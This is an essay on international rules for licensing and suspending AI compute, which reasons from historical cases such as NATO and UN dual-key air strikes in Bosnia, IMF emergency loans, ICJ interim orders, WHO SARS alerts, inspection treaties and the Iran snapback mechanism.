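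His argument applies more strongly to the finding than to the period before the board decides. Whether a delay is dangerous depends on what the accused state can do in the meantime. For much of 2004 and 2005, Iran's enrichment equipment stood idle under the Agency's seals, so waiting did relatively little harm. But North Korea unloaded its reactor while the Council hesitated, and since June 2025 nobody outside Iran has been able to check Iran's stockpile. The board had to negotiate each suspension with Iran because it had no means of imposing one. A compute keyholder could impose one by letting a licence expire. The chips would then stand idle while the keyholder took weeks to decide whether the state had broken the rules.

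## Two organizations that must both agree: air strikes in Bosnia, 1993 to 1995

From August 1993 until the war in Bosnia ended in late 1995, NATO aircraft could bomb ground targets only if both NATO and the United Nations approved. This arrangement, known as the dual key, resembles a compute authorization that two separate bodies must sign. In May 1995, NATO aircraft struck within 13 minutes of the UN's approval. Less than seven weeks later, at Srebrenica, they bombed only after the town had fallen.

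The war began in April 1992, during the break-up of Yugoslavia. Bosnian Serb forces had most of the heavy weapons and soon held most of the land. The UN sent a peacekeeping force, UNPROFOR, mainly to help deliver aid. In 1993 the Security Council declared Sarajevo, Srebrenica and four other towns "safe areas", and authorized 7,600 more troops to deter attacks on them. Fewer than 3,000 had arrived seven months later, so the UN relied on the threat of NATO air power.

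### Who held the UN key

Close air support meant bombing forces that were attacking peacekeepers at that moment. Air strikes could hit targets far from any fighting, such as ammunition stores, for a wider military or political purpose. The commander of NATO's forces in southern Europe, an American admiral, held NATO's key for both. The UN's key changed hands several times. The table draws on the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), a report by Secretary-General Kofi Annan, and on Bucknam's *Responsibility of Command* (2003), a study by a US Air Force officer.

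| From | UN key for close air support | UN key for air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 1993 | Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, for the first use | Boutros-Ghali, for the first use |
| 28 January 1994 | Yasushi Akashi, his civilian representative, for operations around Srebrenica and Tuzla | Boutros-Ghali |
| 16 February 1994 | Akashi, anywhere in Bosnia | Boutros-Ghali |
| Late July 1995 | General Bernard Janvier, the UN force commander | Janvier |

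In practice the division of authority was less clear. Akashi authorized air strikes in May 1995, yet on 11 July he declined Boutros-Ghali's offer to delegate that power to him. On 9 July he gave Janvier the key for close air support, but two days later he approved the decisive request himself.

Boulden notes in *NATO and the United Nations During UNPROFOR* that NATO's involvement added a layer of political decision-making as well as aircraft. NATO usually approved close air support in advance. Its aircraft flew to the scene while the request was still moving through the UN, and Bucknam writes that NATO never refused a legitimate request. But in April 1994 a Serb missile brought down a British jet that was hunting for a tank near Gorazde, another safe area. The NATO commander then said he would approve only attacks on larger, strategic targets, because searching for single tanks put his pilots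 at too much risk, but UN commanders wanted to hit only the weapons that were doing the firing.

### The first requests

On 12 March 1994 French peacekeepers near Bihac came under Serb fire and made the UN's first request for close air support. Two NATO aircraft arrived within minutes, and a gunship later circled overhead with a Serb gun in its sights. Akashi had gained the power to approve such requests less than a month earlier, but he still consulted Boutros-Ghali in New York and tried to telephone the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadzic. General Jean Cot, the force commander, warned Akashi that he would bear all the responsibility if he refused, and that the press would hear about it the next day.

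Akashi approved the attack at about midnight, after the gunship had left the area. When it came back, the controllers on the ground had lost sight of the Serb gun and would not let the crew fire. Bucknam puts the wait for approval at several hours. A more exact figure isn't possible because neither his account nor the UN's gives the time of the request.

NATO had acted much faster twelve days earlier, when it needed only its own approval. Its pilots were enforcing a UN ban on military flights over Bosnia when they found six Serb jets, and they shot down four of them within about 15 minutes. Comparing the two cases somewhat overstates the delay caused by the dual key, because the pilots had watched the jets attack a town and ran little risk in shooting at them, whereas any bombing near Bihac could have led to reprisals against peacekeepers.

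The UN could also approve a request quickly. On 10 April 1994, as Serb forces closed in on Gorazde, it approved one shortly before 17:00. At about 18:25 the pilots bombed an artillery command post, after clouds had hidden the tank they were looking for. Four days later the Serbs seized about 150 UN personnel.

### Hostages and reluctant governments

Mortar fire killed eleven people in Sarajevo on 7 May 1995. General Rupert Smith, who commanded UNPROFOR in Bosnia, asked for air strikes, and Akashi refused. Later that month Smith ordered both sides to stop firing heavy weapons by noon on 25 May. The Serbs kept firing, and Akashi authorized air strikes at 16:20. At 16:33 a NATO officer told him that six aircraft had attacked two ammunition bunkers.

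After a second round of strikes the next day, more than 400 UN personnel were hostages or trapped in Serb territory. Serb television showed some of them handcuffed to possible targets. Akashi told Smith to put the safety of UN personnel ahead of the mission's mandate for the time being.

The Serbs released the hostages between 2 and 18 June, and journalists reported that the UN had promised an end to air attacks in return. Janvier had met the Serb commander, Ratko Mladic, three times that month. Mladic had brought him an agreement to that effect, but Janvier told New York that he had refused to sign it, and the UN investigation found no evidence of a deal. Someone senior to Janvier may have made a promise. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia said that President Jacques Chirac of France had assured him that air strikes were over. Bucknam cites accounts, one based on a cable from Akashi, in which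 Chirac gave a similar guarantee to President Slobodan Milosevic of Serbia by telephone.

These accounts are second-hand and concern only one government, but there is firmer evidence that other governments were reluctant too. Smith complained that neither his superiors nor the main troop contributors wanted to escalate the use of force. On 30 May Boutros-Ghali proposed that UNPROFOR give up any commitment to use force to deter attacks on the safe areas. The Security Council was divided and did not respond.

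The United States was more willing to bomb, and it had no ground troops in Bosnia for the Serbs to seize. The governments with troops there could have blocked air strikes under almost any procedure, so the dual key alone does not explain what happened in July.

### Srebrenica, 6 to 11 July 1995

A lightly armed Dutch battalion was protecting Srebrenica. Its requests for air support went first to a regional headquarters in Tuzla, then to UNPROFOR in Sarajevo, and finally to Janvier and Akashi in Zagreb. On 3 June, while the Serbs still held hundreds of hostages, officers in the chain of command below Zagreb discouraged one request. The Serbs began their main attack on 6 July.

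| Request | Response | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July, between 13:00 and 14:00 | Tuzla approved; the chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged it | He thought Janvier's rules allowed air power only as a last resort |
| 8 July, early afternoon | The same chief of staff discouraged it | He preferred to withdraw the soldiers from their post |
| 10 July, morning or midday (disputed) | Not approved, if anyone made it | No written record exists |
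| 10 July, evening | Tuzla and Sarajevo approved; Janvier put it off until morning | Darkness, and the risk of hitting friendly forces |
| 11 July, 07:45 | May never have reached Sarajevo | Officers' memories conflict |
| 11 July, later that morning | Akashi approved at 12:17 | Two bombs at about 14:40 |

The chief of staff in Sarajevo was Dutch, as were the two senior officers in Zagreb who agreed with him on 6 July, so indifference to the battalion is an unlikely explanation. They also thought that the Serbs wanted only the southern edge of the enclave.

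On the evening of 10 July, NATO had aircraft that could fly at night and arrive within an hour, but Janvier decided that Dutch infantry on the ground had a better chance of stopping Serb infantry than aircraft did. The Dutch commander in Srebrenica agreed that air support would not be useful then, and asked for it to be ready by 06:00.

By the UN's count, officers turned down at least three requests, on 6 July, 8 July and the evening of 10 July. The total could be as high as five, counting the disputed request of 10 July and the one that may have been lost on 11 July. A press release from the Tuzla headquarters mentioned two requests on the morning of 11 July alone.

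On 9 July an aide told Akashi that no request had reached Zagreb, which was true because Sarajevo had stopped them all. That evening Sarajevo sent Zagreb a written request, to be used if the Serbs attacked a new Dutch blocking position south of the town. Janvier and Akashi signed that request on 11 July. The day before, a member of the Security Council had asked for a chronology of the requests, and the Secretary-General's representative had given no clear answer. Apparently nobody in the Secretariat knew of the earlier refusals.

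### Seven hours from request to bombs

The events of 11 July show how long each step could take.

| Step on 11 July | Time | Since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion sends a request | 07:45 | |
| A request reaches Sarajevo through Tuzla | About 10:00 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Sarajevo has a full target list and forwards it | About 10:45 | 45 minutes |
| Zagreb receives the request | About 11:00 | 15 minutes |
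| Janvier advises Akashi to approve | 12:00 | 1 hour |
| Akashi approves | 12:17 | 17 minutes |
| Two aircraft drop two bombs | About 14:40 | 2 hours 23 minutes |

About half an hour of the first delay arose in Tuzla, where a staff officer may have rejected the request as incomplete or on the wrong form. The fax line may also have been down. The Dutch soldiers and the staff in Zagreb also had a more basic misunderstanding. At 07:00 the soldiers were in their bunkers, expecting air strikes to begin automatically, while the staff were waiting to hear that the Serbs had resumed their attack. NATO aircraft had been in the air since 06:00, and with no attack under way they left for Italy to refuel.

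Counting from the renewed Serb attack at about 11:00, approval from Zagreb took 77 minutes. Even instant approval might not have helped, because NATO did not expect the aircraft back until about 14:00. By 14:07 the Serb flag was flying over a bakery in the town. The refusals of the previous days probably mattered more than the slow paperwork that morning.

After the bombing, Serb forces threatened to shell the refugees and kill their Dutch hostages. The Dutch defence minister telephoned Akashi and asked him to stop the attacks, and Akashi agreed. The Netherlands had no key, but because Serb forces held its soldiers, it had something close to a veto. Over the following days Serb forces executed thousands of men and boys. In 1999 the Red Cross still listed 7,336 people from Srebrenica as missing.

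Bucknam considers it unrealistic to think that air power could have defended Srebrenica. However, Serb documents and officials later indicated that the attack began with limited aims, and that the Serbs decided to take the town only when they saw that UNPROFOR would not stop them. If that is right, a few bombs on 6 or 8 July might have been enough to save the town, though they might also have led to the deaths of hostages.

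Annan, who had run UN peacekeeping in 1995, wrote that he and his colleagues had been so reluctant because they feared that bombing would make the UN a party to the war, that they would not be able to stop it once it began, that it would disrupt aid, and that the Serbs would take revenge on peacekeepers. He thought the hostage crisis had shown that these fears had some basis. But he wrote that they had been wrong to say repeatedly in public that they would use air power only as a last resort.

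### London and the market shelling

Ministers from fifteen countries joined their British hosts in London on 21 July. The British chairman announced that an attack on Gorazde would meet a "substantial and decisive response", although Russia objected that his conclusions did not fully reflect its views. On 25 July NATO's council authorized air strikes to defend Gorazde for as long as the UN and NATO military commanders together thought necessary. Akashi worried that the strikes would become automatic. Boutros-Ghali supported NATO's decision anyway and transferred the UN key to Janvier. On 1 August NATO extended the arrangement to Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihac.

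Shortly after 11:00 on 28 August, a mortar round killed 37 people in and around Sarajevo's Markale market. Janvier was away on personal business, so Smith held the key. UN investigators concluded that the Serbs had fired the round. Smith concealed this from Mladic because a unit of peacekeepers was still leaving Gorazde through Serb territory. The unit got out that evening, and Smith turned the key at about 20:00, nine hours after the shelling. The Secretariat in New York learned of his decision six hours later.

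NATO's bombing began at 03:00 on 30 August, 31 hours after Smith's decision. He and the NATO commander had agreed to start as soon as weather and technical conditions allowed. The first bombs fell 40 hours after the shelling, a much longer delay than the seven hours at Srebrenica, but the response was larger and NATO kept it up for longer. The commanders paused the campaign for talks with Mladic, then resumed it on 5 September with 90 aircraft when he failed to withdraw his heavy weapons from around Sarajevo.

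**The agreement also changed who could stop the bombing.** Akashi had earlier ended the attack at Srebrenica after one telephone call. Now the strikes would continue until both commanders judged that the threat to Sarajevo had passed. Akashi told Karadzic that UN officials could not halt them.

### Delegation or political will?

The strongest evidence for delegation comes from comparing the two shellings of Sarajevo. Smith wanted air strikes after both. In May he had to ask Akashi, who refused, but in August he could decide without consulting his superiors or the governments whose troops he commanded. Chance may also have helped, because Janvier was away in August. He had argued for caution all year and might have hesitated.

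But much else had changed since May. Governments had promised to respond, and Smith had spent two months moving peacekeepers out of reach of the Serbs. Britain and France had sent heavy artillery. American negotiators also wanted a credible threat of bombing to support their peace talks. After an earlier attack on the same market killed 68 people in February 1994, NATO took four days to issue an ultimatum. It did not bomb that time, because the Serbs withdrew or handed over many of their weapons.

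The fall of Zepa, another safe area, suggests that delegation was not enough. Serb forces were still closing in when Boutros-Ghali gave Janvier the key. Janvier had already told a subordinate that the London meeting had made no commitment to use force there, and NATO did not bomb to save it. The Secretariat also changed its legal position. It had argued that wider use of force would need a new mandate, but in September it told the Security Council that the campaign was consistent with the 1993 resolution on safe areas.

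Delegation probably saved hours. Civilian officials had taken several hours to give approval at Bihac, and the decision in Zagreb about Srebrenica took 77 minutes. Political will better explains why NATO bombed for days in August and September after dropping only two bombs in July. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because governments that had decided to fight were also more willing to let a general choose when to strike.

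### What carries over to compute

Air strikes in Bosnia needed approval from both organizations, so disagreement prevented bombing and helped the army that was advancing. If chips needed two signatures to keep running, disagreement would instead stop them. But if both keyholders had to order an emergency halt at a data centre, either could block it, as in Bosnia, and let a dangerous training run finish.

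A compute keyholder could prevent lost requests with a fairly simple rule that every alarm must go to all the keyholders at once, with a time stamp. A junior officer could then advise against action but could not keep the alarm from them. The decision should also be easier than in Bosnia, because an official can reverse a mistaken suspension of compute but not a bombing.

Hostage-taking would be harder to guard against. A government could seize the inspectors stationed at its data centres, and their own governments might then press the keyholder to hold back. Refusing a licence from abroad would reduce that risk, but stopping the chips on site could still require people there. The Bosnian Serbs had no seat on the Security Council, yet they deterred several governments by seizing a few hundred people. A major power that hosted many of the world's AI chips could pressure a keyholder without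 taking hostages.

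## Who may act alone

In the summer of 1995, NATO and the UN let two commanders decide on air strikes in Bosnia without asking their superiors, and decisions became faster. A treaty that gave a compute official similar freedom would have to specify who receives the power, which acts it covers, what triggers it, how long each act lasts and who reviews it. Drafters should settle these points before an emergency. According to *The Transboundary Crisis*, a study of crises that cross borders, organizations have rarely worked out beforehand who may decide what. Centralizing decisions is the usual remedy, but it raises questions of legitimacy, and governments are reluctant to give an international body authority when the stakes are high.

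### Opening a fast procedure

The mildest form of delegation lets an official start an emergency procedure but leaves the decision to the board. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, adopted such a procedure in September 1995. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Policies and Procedures* traces it to a recommendation the G7 group of rich countries made at its Halifax summit that year.

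Under the IMF's *Emergency Financing Mechanism* (1995), the managing director, who heads the staff, makes an initial judgement that a member faces an emergency and immediately tells the Executive Board. Staff then negotiate a programme of economic reforms with the country, with no time limit, and brief the board as they go. Once they have an agreement, they aim to send the board the papers within about five days. The board should be ready to decide as early as 48 to 72 hours later, so a decision can come about a week after the agreement.

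The IMF used this procedure for South Korea in 1997, when foreign banks were calling in their loans and the country was running out of dollars. *Asian Flu*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, describes how the request came about. In early November the IMF's deputy head, Stanley Fischer, urged Korean officials to prepare for a possible loan. They refused, partly because they thought borrowing from the IMF was beneath a member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries. On 16 November the managing director, Michel Camdessus, flew to Seoul for secret talks and stayed in a hotel under an assumed name, because the finance minister feared news of the visit would cause a panic. Three days later the president dismissed that minister, and the government withdrew its invitation to Fischer, who went anyway.

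Korea asked the IMF for help on 21 November, and Camdessus briefed the board the same day. The board approved a loan of about $21 billion on 4 December, 13 days after the request. The Korean government had hesitated for about two weeks before asking, and the IMF could not shorten that delay because it cannot lend to a country that has not asked.

Governments accept this kind of delegation easily because they keep the final say. The IMF had used the procedure for six countries by October 2008 (IMF 2008). But the procedure gives the executive head more power than the rules suggest. Camdessus had discussed Korea's reserves and its need for money with the finance minister five days before he reported to the board. The procedure is also too slow for most emergencies involving compute. Thirteen days would just meet a 14-day deadline for approving a planned training run, but a suspension needed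 within six hours would leave no time to circulate papers to a board and have it read them.

### Acts that can be undone

Letting someone act before the full facts are known is easiest to justify when a reversible act could prevent irreversible harm. Courts have long issued interim orders on this reasoning. In 1999 Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the American authorities had not told of his right to contact his consulate. The state had executed his brother Karl on 24 February. Germany took the case to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, on 2 March, the day before Walter's execution was due. The court recorded Germany's argument that without an urgent order the United States would execute Walter before the judges could consider the case.

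The International Court of Justice announced its order at 7 p.m. on 3 March, according to its press release *LaGrand (Germany v. United States of America)* (1999). That was 11 a.m. in Arizona, about a day after Germany had filed. The order called on the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution until the court had decided the case. The judges had to consider whether the court appeared to have jurisdiction, whether there was a risk of irreparable damage, and whether the matter was urgent, according to the law report *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (2021), but they did not have to decide who was right.

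The International Court of Justice made this decision as a group, with fourteen judges listed as present. They saved time by ruling without a hearing, so a group can act within a day if it is willing to postpone a step. The court's president, Stephen Schwebel, was American, so the vice-president presided instead. A compute treaty could borrow that rule and bar officials from leading decisions about their own countries.

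Despite the order, the US Supreme Court declined to stop LaGrand's execution, and Arizona carried it out later the same day, according to the legal publisher vLex. The year before, the International Court of Justice had taken six days to issue a similar order at Paraguay's request, and Virginia had executed the prisoner anyway. A faster decision would not have helped either man, because the court depended on American officials to carry out its orders. A keyholder who refused to renew a licence would need much less cooperation from the state concerned.

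Like a stay of execution, a short suspension of compute can be reversed. A training run stopped by mistake can resume a few days later, but no later ruling can recall copies of a finished model. This difference justifies giving one official the power to suspend compute while requiring several signatures to approve a large run.

Releasing a grant in parts can make some grants easier to undo. The IMF (1997) announced that Korea could draw about $5.6 billion of its loan at once, roughly a quarter of the total. The next two payments depended on reviews on 18 December and 8 January. A cap on the amount works in a similar way. A WHO emergency fund can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours of an approved request, according to *Time frames*, the 2026 article on crisis expertise. A compute official could likewise have the power to grant a few hours on a small cluster, while the board would decide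 on anything larger.

### Written triggers, and what SARS did to them

Officials with a written trigger know when they may act and can cite it afterwards to justify their decision. But the trigger covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw. When SARS spread from southern China in early 2003, the binding international health rules covered cholera, plague and yellow fever. *Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control*, an article published that March, described a WHO power to make recommendations in international health emergencies as a proposal for future rules. The WHO's constitution already allowed it to make recommendations, but gave that authority to the assembly of member states.

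The director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, acted without waiting for new rules. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. Early on 15 March Singapore reported that a doctor who had treated SARS patients had fallen ill and was flying home from New York. The WHO issued an emergency travel advisory the same day. On 2 April it advised travellers to postpone trips to Hong Kong and neighbouring Guangdong province, and on 23 April it added Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto.

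Canada protested that the advice on Toronto was unjustified. The WHO lifted it after a week, saying the disease had stopped spreading in the community. The episode shows that an organization can easily withdraw a warning, but that doing so does not undo all the harm, since hotels in Toronto could not recover their cancelled bookings. The WHO may also have withdrawn the advice too soon, because a second cluster of cases was found in the city in late May.

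Scholars disagree about this kind of conduct. *Global public health leadership* praises Brundtland for quickly getting governments to act and for challenging them when necessary. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, is more wary of emergency action in general, arguing that bodies such as the WHO, the UN Security Council and the European Union have stretched the limits of their authority in large crises. Both views fit the events of 2003, because Brundtland's warnings helped to contain the disease but rested on an authority that no government had clearly given her.

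Powers that an official takes in a crisis also tend to last. In May 2003 the member states asked the director-general to issue such alerts when necessary, after informing the government concerned, and the 2005 regulations made the power permanent. *To tier or not to tier* argues that something similar happened when the 2024 amendments wrote the power to declare a pandemic emergency into law. It also argues that the WHO's new duties to keep medical products flowing during an emergency may enlarge the organization's powers in practice. But the South Centre found no new powers in the amendments.

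| Procedure | Who could act first | Fixed time limit | Timed use | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF emergency lending | Managing director opened it; board decided | About five days for papers, then 48 to 72 hours | 13 days from Korea's request to the loan | First review due 14 days after approval |
| Interim order of the International Court of Justice | The full bench, without a hearing | None | About one day | Final judgment after nearly 28 months |
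| WHO alerts during SARS | Director-general | None | Same day as Singapore's report | Assembly of member states, in May 2003 |

Some board members worried that the IMF's procedure had no objective criteria for an emergency, and others replied that nobody could define an emergency in advance. They agreed to let the managing director judge whether a situation was "truly exceptional". A vague test like this can cover a new danger, but critics can dispute every use of it. If the test were an exact FLOP limit, a developer who knew the limit could stay just below it.

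A compute treaty could list the clear cases, such as an unauthorized run above the limit or a refused inspection, and let one official suspend a cluster on that basis alone. It could also allow suspensions for unlisted dangers, but for a shorter time and only with a second official's agreement. The response to a new kind of threat would then be slower than to a familiar one, but still much faster than a board's.

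### One official or three

An official who can act alone is an obvious target for pressure. WHO staff delayed acting on Ebola in 2014 partly because they expected governments to be angry. An official may also have private views about the right outcome, as ElBaradei did over Iran in 2005. Overreaction is harder to document, because if the danger never arrives, nobody can show whether the precaution prevented it.

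One remedy is to give the same power to several deputies in different cities. Suppose that three deputies decide independently, and that a government can talk each of them out of a suspension half the time. If any one of them can order the suspension, the government will prevent it only one time in eight. But if any one of them could also approve a dangerous training run, and the government could talk each of them into it half the time, it would get its approval seven times in eight. Letting each deputy act alone therefore makes the body harder to paralyse but easier to corrupt, which is another reason to let any one of them order a suspension but require at least two to grant an approval.

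Real deputies would not be fully independent. They would read the same reports, have the same employer and perhaps want the same promotion, so a government that had won over one might find the others easier to win over. Three deputies would also make more mistakes than one. If each wrongly suspended a cluster once every five years, the body would do so three times in five years. The main practical benefit may be round-the-clock cover, since deputies in three well-spaced time zones could each take eight hours of the day.

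Legal protection for honest mistakes would give officials one less reason to hesitate. Suspending 100,000 chips for three days would waste about $6 million of hardware time, and few officials would risk being sued for that amount. But WHO staff were already immune from lawsuits over their official acts in 2014, and this did not reduce their fear of offending governments. An official who hopes for a second term also has more to fear from powerful states than one who can serve only once. A treaty could therefore give officials a single long term and let the organization compensate owners for mistaken suspensions.

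### How long a suspension should last

Compensation would be affordable only if suspensions were short. Scher and colleagues would allow thirty days for their director-general's emergency changes, which would be too long for a suspension. Leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips idle for that long would cost about $64 million. A thirty-day suspension would also give the board a reason to put off a difficult decision.

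Three days would be long enough for a well-prepared board to meet. The WHO's Emergency Committee met two days after the Ebola declaration of May 2026. A board of ambassadors who had to wait for instructions from home might need longer, but their governments could prepare if the treaty fixed the time limit in advance.

Officials could abuse short suspensions by repeating them. An official who renewed a three-day suspension nine times would have suspended a cluster for thirty days without asking anybody. The treaty could bar officials from suspending the same cluster again without new evidence, and require a different deputy to judge whether the evidence was new. People could still argue over what qualified, since almost any new sensor reading could count as evidence. A yearly limit on how many days officials could suspend any one cluster without the board would be cruder but harder to evade.

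### Haste, reasons and review

*Time frames* examines what happens to expert advice when an organization values speed. At the WHO, staff who coordinate surveillance data combine reports from many sources into one risk level, from low to very high. A single level is easy to act on, but it can hide disagreements among experts. The experts also tend to come from the organization's existing network, so fewer outsiders can object. At the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, software that analyses drone images has cut damage assessment from weeks to hours. The study relies mainly on the organizations' own documents and does not try to measure whether rapid response works, so overconfidence remains a plausible but unmeasured danger.

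The IMF's own evaluators later found that staff had changed a crucial assumption about Korea's loan at almost the last moment. Staff had first expected foreign banks to renew only 20 percent of their short-term loans to Korea, which meant the country would need a very large sum. They had also counted on extra money from other governments. When they learned they could not rely on it, they raised the assumed renewal rate to 80 percent, which made the loan appear large enough.

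Neither percentage appeared in the papers for the programme. The staff report gave the total financing need as $55 billion in its text and $33 billion in a table, without explanation. The board approved the programme anyway, and it failed within three weeks. On 24 December the IMF and Korea announced a stronger programme, after central banks and finance ministries had pressed commercial banks to maintain their loans. At the first briefing, on 21 November, Germany's representative on the board had argued that creditors should be forced to contribute, but the American representative had disagreed.

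Haste was only part of the problem. Korean officials had concealed how little foreign currency they could use, and the staff, who had assumed about $30 billion, found about $11 billion. The large shareholder governments were also unwilling to commit more money or pressure their banks. The evaluators concluded that governments accepted the main features of the second programme only after the first had failed. A slower decision might therefore have produced the same poor programme later, with less foreign currency left.

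Two of the proposed safeguards, written reasons and an early review, would have addressed different parts of this failure. If the staff had had to give written reasons, a board member could have asked why they expected four times as many renewals as before. An early review limits the damage when nobody questions the reasons. The IMF's rules provided for a full review within one to two months, but Korea's first review was due after two weeks, before most of the money had gone out. Both safeguards would also suit compute. An official who suspended a cluster would have to tell the board at once which instrument raised the alarm, what else could explain the reading and what evidence would change the decision.

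Whether the keyholder should publish its reasons is a harder question. Publication would make it more difficult for a government to press an official in private, but it could also teach an evader how the keyholder had detected the run. Camdessus's use of an assumed name in Seoul is a reminder that publicity can itself cause harm. Giving the board full reasons immediately and publishing a redacted version after a few weeks would keep most of the benefit of publication.

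The review should be automatic, because officials who have made a mistake have little reason to ask for one. But a board may not correct every error. If an official has yielded to a powerful state, that state may also have allies or a seat on the board. Review therefore protects better against an official's private views and overreactions than against pressure from governments.

### When a halt does lasting harm

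The argument for letting one official suspend compute depends on suspensions being cheap. If a suspension costs S and the suspected harm would cost H, suspending is worthwhile when the probability that the suspicion is right is greater than S/H. With the earlier figures of $2 million for an idle day and $1 billion for the harm, the threshold is 0.2 percent. An official who acted on suspicions at that threshold would be wrong 499 times for every time they were right. The harm prevented would equal the cost of the suspensions, but governments would probably abolish the official's power long before the official had made that many mistakes.

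The threshold rises quickly when people depend on the chips. Suppose a halt disabled the systems that several hospitals used to read scans and set doses. Restoring the licence the next day would not undo any deaths. If the harm was equivalent to $250 million, the official would need to be at least 25 percent sure. If the halt did as much harm as it was meant to prevent, no degree of certainty would justify it.

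During a cyberattack, too, a small emergency grant of compute is the cautious choice, because the effects of withholding it cannot be undone. One deputy should therefore be able to release a capped reserve licence alone, even though larger grants need more signatures.

Rivalry between states is a less obvious exception. If the keyholder suspended one country's largest training cluster while a rival's kept running, the first country could later resume work but could not recover the lost time. Losing three days would rarely matter much, but repeated suspensions might, and the affected government would suspect that they were meant to slow it down. A suspension can also warn a guilty operator, who may have hours to copy the unfinished model elsewhere if the chips keep running until their licence expires.

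The keyholder can reduce some of this harm by slowing the connections between chips instead of stopping the chips. The treaty could also list the clusters that essential services depend on, and require two deputies to agree before halting a listed cluster completely. The deputies would need to answer within an hour, because an attacker might be using the cluster.

Such a list would give developers an incentive to run a hospital's software on the same chips as their largest training runs, to protect those runs from a sudden halt. To remove that incentive, the treaty would have to make it a condition of listing that a protected cluster do no large-scale training.

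## What happens when nobody decides

A treaty can set a deadline for a decision, but governments may still disagree when the deadline arrives. A default rule fixes what happens then. Governments that like the default gain from delay, because they only have to prevent a decision, and their opponents have to find the votes to change it. Suppose an official has suspended a cluster for three days while the board considers the case. If the cluster restarts automatically on the fourth day, its government will want the board to keep talking, but if it stays off until the board votes, rival governments will want to prolong the discussion.

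### Two ways to start an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test ban treaty both let one government request a short-notice inspection of another's territory. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, such a "challenge inspection" goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The accuser and the accused may not vote, so if both sit on the council, the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members. The council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, and its deliberations may not delay the inspectors.

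Under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, an inspection needs 30 votes from a council of 51 within 96 hours. If 22 members do not vote, the inspection cannot go ahead, even if nobody opposes it.

The IAEA board's 2011 vote on Syria shows how much this difference can matter. Of the board's 35 members, 17 voted in favor and 6 against. With the same split, an inspection would have gone ahead under the chemical weapons rule, because opponents would have needed 27 votes to stop it. The test ban rule, scaled down to 35 members, would have required 21 votes in favor, leaving supporters four short.

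Under the test ban treaty, the council must approve an inspection before it starts, but the inspection then continues by default. The inspectors must send the council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to end it. Drilling for samples needs a majority in favour, as does extending the inspection by up to 70 days beyond the usual 60. If the inspectors later recommend ending the inspection, it ends unless two-thirds of the members object. A government facing inspection would therefore gain from deadlock over starting or drilling, but not from deadlock over whether to continue.

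Neither starting rule has faced a real test. The test ban treaty is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, but no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so would have to accuse another state openly and reveal some of what it knew. If the inspectors found nothing, the council could consider whether the accuser had abused the procedure and should pay part of the cost. The rule may have deterred some cheating, but its default in favour of action applies only after a government requests an inspection.

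### Oil shortages

The 1974 agreement behind the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of mainly oil-importing countries, gives the task of starting the process to the secretariat. The text on Likumi.lv, a Latvian legal portal, requires the secretariat to make a finding when the group's oil supply falls, or is likely to fall, by at least 7 percent of normal consumption. Four steps follow, each with a limit of 48 hours:

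1. A committee of member states meets to check the data.
2. The committee reports to the governing board.
3. The board meets.
4. The board may cancel, reduce or postpone the emergency measures, but only by a special majority.

If the board does none of these things, the measures stand. Members then have 15 days to cut their consumption by 7 percent and share the available oil. The process can take up to 23 days, including eight for deciding.

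The drafters also allowed for a secretariat that stays silent. Any member can ask it for a finding and, if none comes within 72 hours, take the case to the committee and then the board. The board could decide about nine days after the request. An overcautious secretariat would therefore slow the process only slightly, but it would reverse the default, because a majority would have to agree that the shortage was large enough.

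IEA members have released oil stocks together six times, according to the agency's *Oil security and emergency response*. The largest release came on 11 March 2026, after war disrupted supplies from the Middle East. Members agreed to each one, and the automatic sharing plan has apparently never started. Voluntary releases are easier to match to the size of a shortage, and members don't have to wait for a 7 percent loss. The automatic plan might still encourage them to agree, since it would apply if they did not, but the six releases don't show whether it had that effect.

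### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a default rule that worked against permanent members of the Security Council. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. If Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* avoided this by making the return of the old sanctions the default, a procedure known as snapback:

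1. A state that is a participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is a serious failure to comply.
2. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on it within 30 days of the notice.
4. Unless the Council adopts it, the sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

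The government that gave notice could stop the process by telling the Council that the problem was solved. A veto could no longer protect Iran, because vetoing the resolution to continue sanctions relief would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and the United States could each cast that veto, no matter how many other members wanted the relief to continue.

A second default in the resolution favoured Iran. On 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption, the sanctions relief would become permanent unless snapback had already happened. Because snapback took 30 days, anyone who wanted to use it had to give notice by mid-September.

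Governments had already disagreed about who could trigger snapback. The United States left the deal in 2018. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that it could still trigger snapback because the resolution gave it that right by name. Most other Council members rejected the claim, and the sanctions did not return.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns over its uranium stockpile and negotiated seriously. Iran reached an agreement with the IAEA in September, but the three governments did not think Iran had met their conditions.

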